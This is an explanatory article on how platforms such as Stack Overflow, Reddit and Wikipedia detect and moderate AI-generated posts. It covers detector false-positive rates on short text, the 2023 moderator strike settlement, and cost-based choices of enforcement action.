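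### The settlement

The two sides reached an agreement on 2 August, and the organisers called off the strike five days later. Moderators could again remove AI answers if they had one strong sign of AI use or several weak ones. They would normally warn users before suspending them. The company also agreed to test how well moderators could recognise AI answers.

Stack Exchange announced the interim policy without listing the signs. The moderators had asked the company to keep them secret because a public list would help people avoid detection. *Reshaping platform governmentality* (Renard, Laaksonen et al., 2026) identifies these confidential signs as one of the main ways the strike changed the network's moderation. The secrecy makes it harder for innocent users to defend themselves, because they can't explain away a sign they haven't been shown.

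Several weak signs can also mislead if they share a cause. If each of three signs is four times as likely in an AI answer as in a human one, treating them as independent raises a 5% probability of AI authorship to 77%. But if a naturally formal style explains all three, they count as one sign, and the probability rises only to 17%.

The settlement also improved appeals. Philippe had reported that staff couldn't verify many of the suspensions that users appealed, a problem that almost never arose with other offences. The negotiations revealed that the company's internal guidance had discouraged staff from asking moderators to explain their decisions, which was probably one reason. Under the new policy, moderators had to be able to tell the company, if asked, which signs they had used.

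### The rule in 2026

As of July 2026, Stack Overflow banned AI-generated text everywhere except in users' profiles. The ban covers asking a chatbot to reword an answer that the user wrote. Such rewording would be very hard to prove from a short answer, because the content is the user's own and the model may have changed only a few words.

Stack Overflow's *What is this site's policy on content generated by generative artificial intelligence* says that moderators will probably delete AI-generated content, along with any reputation earned from it, and may warn the author or suspend repeat offenders. The page explains that people come to the site for answers that a human has written and checked, and that they could have asked a chatbot themselves. These reasons apply even when AI answers are correct, so they have held up better than the original complaint about accuracy, as current models are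 far better programmers than the ChatGPT of 2022.

Reminding people of the rule has helped. Stack Exchange (2024) tested a banner beside the answer box and reported fewer flags for AI content, with no significant change in how often people answered. Some users may have disguised their AI answers more carefully instead of stopping, but the site can remind people of the rule without accusing anyone or using a detector.

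Moderators also have far fewer posts to check. The site received 109,120 new questions in November 2022 and 969 in September 2026, according to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026). The company said in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) that 64% of developers in its 2026 survey visited the site less often for simple questions.

The company has meanwhile created separate places for AI content. DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* describes a trial on other sites in the network that kept AI answers hidden until users had checked and edited them. In June, Stack Overflow (2026) announced a site where AI agents exchange solutions. Under its instructions, an agent must show each draft to the person in charge before publishing it. Readers know that agents write the posts, so they don't have to work out where a short answer came from.

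### A million short comments

Wrongly flagged human answers are a much bigger problem when a detector scans every post than when it judges only a few suspicious ones. The company tested one detector on 500 answers from before ChatGPT, each at least 400 characters long. Even at a threshold of 0.9 out of 1, it wrongly flagged one in 13. The company estimated that in early 2023 the site was receiving about 28,000 answers a week, of which AI wrote about 700. At that rate, the detector would have flagged about 2,100 human answers a week, and about three in four of its flags would have been wrong even if it had caught every AI answer.

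Larger platforms face the same problem with even shorter text. Gilbert (2026), in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, gives estimates of about 5% AI content on Reddit and up to 40% on LinkedIn. The table shows how two detectors would classify a million 50-token comments. The first has the true-positive rate (21.6%) and false-positive rate (4.9%) measured for Binoculars at that length. The second is hypothetical and catches 95% of AI comments while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones.

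| AI share | Detector | AI comments flagged | Human comments flagged | Flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Binoculars | 10,800 | 46,550 | 81% |
| 40% | Binoculars | 86,400 | 29,400 | 25% |
| 50% | Binoculars | 108,000 | 24,500 | 18% |
| 5% | Better detector | 47,500 | 9,500 | 17% |
| 50% | Better detector | 475,000 | 5,000 | 1% |

If AI writes 5% of comments, about four in five of Binoculars' flags are wrong, and it misses 39,200 AI comments. Reviewing every flag at two minutes each would take moderators about 1,900 hours, and in most cases they might still be unable to tell from the wording whether AI wrote the comment.

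A platform therefore can't rely on a share of correct flags measured on an even mix of AI and human comments. If AI writes 5% of comments, a detector must be 361 times as likely to flag an AI comment as a human one for 95% of its flags to be correct. A detector that caught 21.6% of AI comments could wrongly flag only about one human comment in 1,700.

### Wikipedia's rule for unreviewed AI pages

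Wikipedia also relies on volunteers. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that AI writes 5% of new articles on its English edition. In 2025 its editors adopted a rule that lets administrators delete AI-generated pages without the usual week of discussion, but only if the pages show clear signs that nobody reviewed the model's output before posting it.

Those signs include text that a chatbot meant for its user ("Here is your Wikipedia article"), references to works that don't exist, and citations that make no sense, such as a paper about beetles in an article on computing. Editors may treat a suspicious style as supporting evidence, but it isn't enough by itself.

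A leftover chatbot phrase is strong evidence of AI authorship because people almost never write one by accident. Suppose such a phrase appears in one AI page in 500 and one human page in a million. Finding it has a likelihood ratio of 2,000, which raises the probability that a page is AI-written from 5% to 99%. Not finding it lowers that probability only from 5% to 4.99%, because 499 in 500 AI pages don't contain it.

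Invented references need more checking. Book numbers (ISBNs) end in a check digit calculated from the other digits, so a modern ISBN with random digits fails the check nine times out of ten. A single mistyped digit also makes it fail, so one bad number may be an honest slip, but several references to books not listed by any library or publisher are hard to explain as typing errors.

Wikipedia's rule also avoids the most difficult question, which is whether AI wrote the page. An AI draft that its author has carefully reviewed and corrected may show no clear signs of AI use, so the rule won't apply. Deleting a page full of invented sources helps readers even if a person made them up.

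The method is less useful for short comments, which seldom have references. A short programming answer may contain a comparable mistake, such as a call to a function that doesn't exist. Anyone can check this by running the code, and the answer should be corrected or removed whether a person or an AI wrote it.

### What a platform can do about a suspicious post

A trust and safety team, the staff who enforce a platform's rules, has to weigh the cost of a wrong accusation against the cost of leaving an AI post alone. If a wrong accusation costs C and a missed AI post costs M, acting makes sense when the probability of AI authorship is above

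C / (C + M)

If wrongly suspending someone is nine times as bad as missing one AI post, the team should be more than 90% sure that a post is AI-written before suspending its author. When 5% of posts are AI-written, a post flagged by Binoculars has a 19% chance of being one of them, and a post flagged by the better detector has an 83% chance, so neither flag is enough for a suspension. For a polite reminder, a mistake might be only a fifth as bad as a missed post. The team would then need to be only 17% sure, and even the Binoculars flag would be enough.

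| Action | Evidence needed | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the post for AI use | A strong trace, an admission or reliable records | An honest author loses a post and perhaps leaves |
| Label it as AI | The same for a firm label, somewhat less for "suspected" | Readers distrust an honest author |
| Slow the account down | A burst of posts or a new account | A genuine newcomer has to wait |
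| Ask the author | A reasonable suspicion | An honest author may feel accused |
| Remove it as spam or as false | Repeated copies, a failed test or a contradicting source | A useful or correct post disappears |
| Act against a coordinated network | Shared timing, behaviour or login records | Unconnected people lose their accounts |

Making accounts wait longer between posts deals directly with the flood of posts that led to Stack Overflow's ban. Early on, the company raised the wait between a new user's first posts from 3 minutes to 30. A delay like this limits a careless person using a chatbot as much as a bot, and the platform doesn't have to tell them apart.

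Asking the author works best when the rules allow some AI use, because the author then risks little by answering honestly. An admission is strong evidence of AI use. Many people who used AI will deny it, so a denial is only weak evidence that the author didn't.

In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a forum operator describes a gentle, automated version of this. An AI agent checks new members' topics for signs of AI writing. When it flags one, it explains why and advises the member on engaging with the forum, and moderators can release the post. The operator found the agent very accurate and said it had reduced arguments, but gave no error rates. The operator introduced it in response to long, formal topics, so it might do much worse on a one-line reply.

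It is usually safest to moderate short text by acting on what a post does. A platform can remove an advertisement repeated across forty accounts, or a false claim about a medicine, without knowing who wrote it. But this saves little work when the fault is hard to find, which was the moderators' original problem with ChatGPT's answers. This approach also can't enforce a rule like Stack Overflow's current one, which bans correct AI answers as well as wrong ones.

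An appeal needs evidence that the first decision didn't use, because running the same detector on the same fifty words will usually give the same result. A reviewer could look at the author's drafts and older posts, and ask the moderator which signs led to the decision. If a detector's score was the only evidence against a short comment, the platform should restore the comment.
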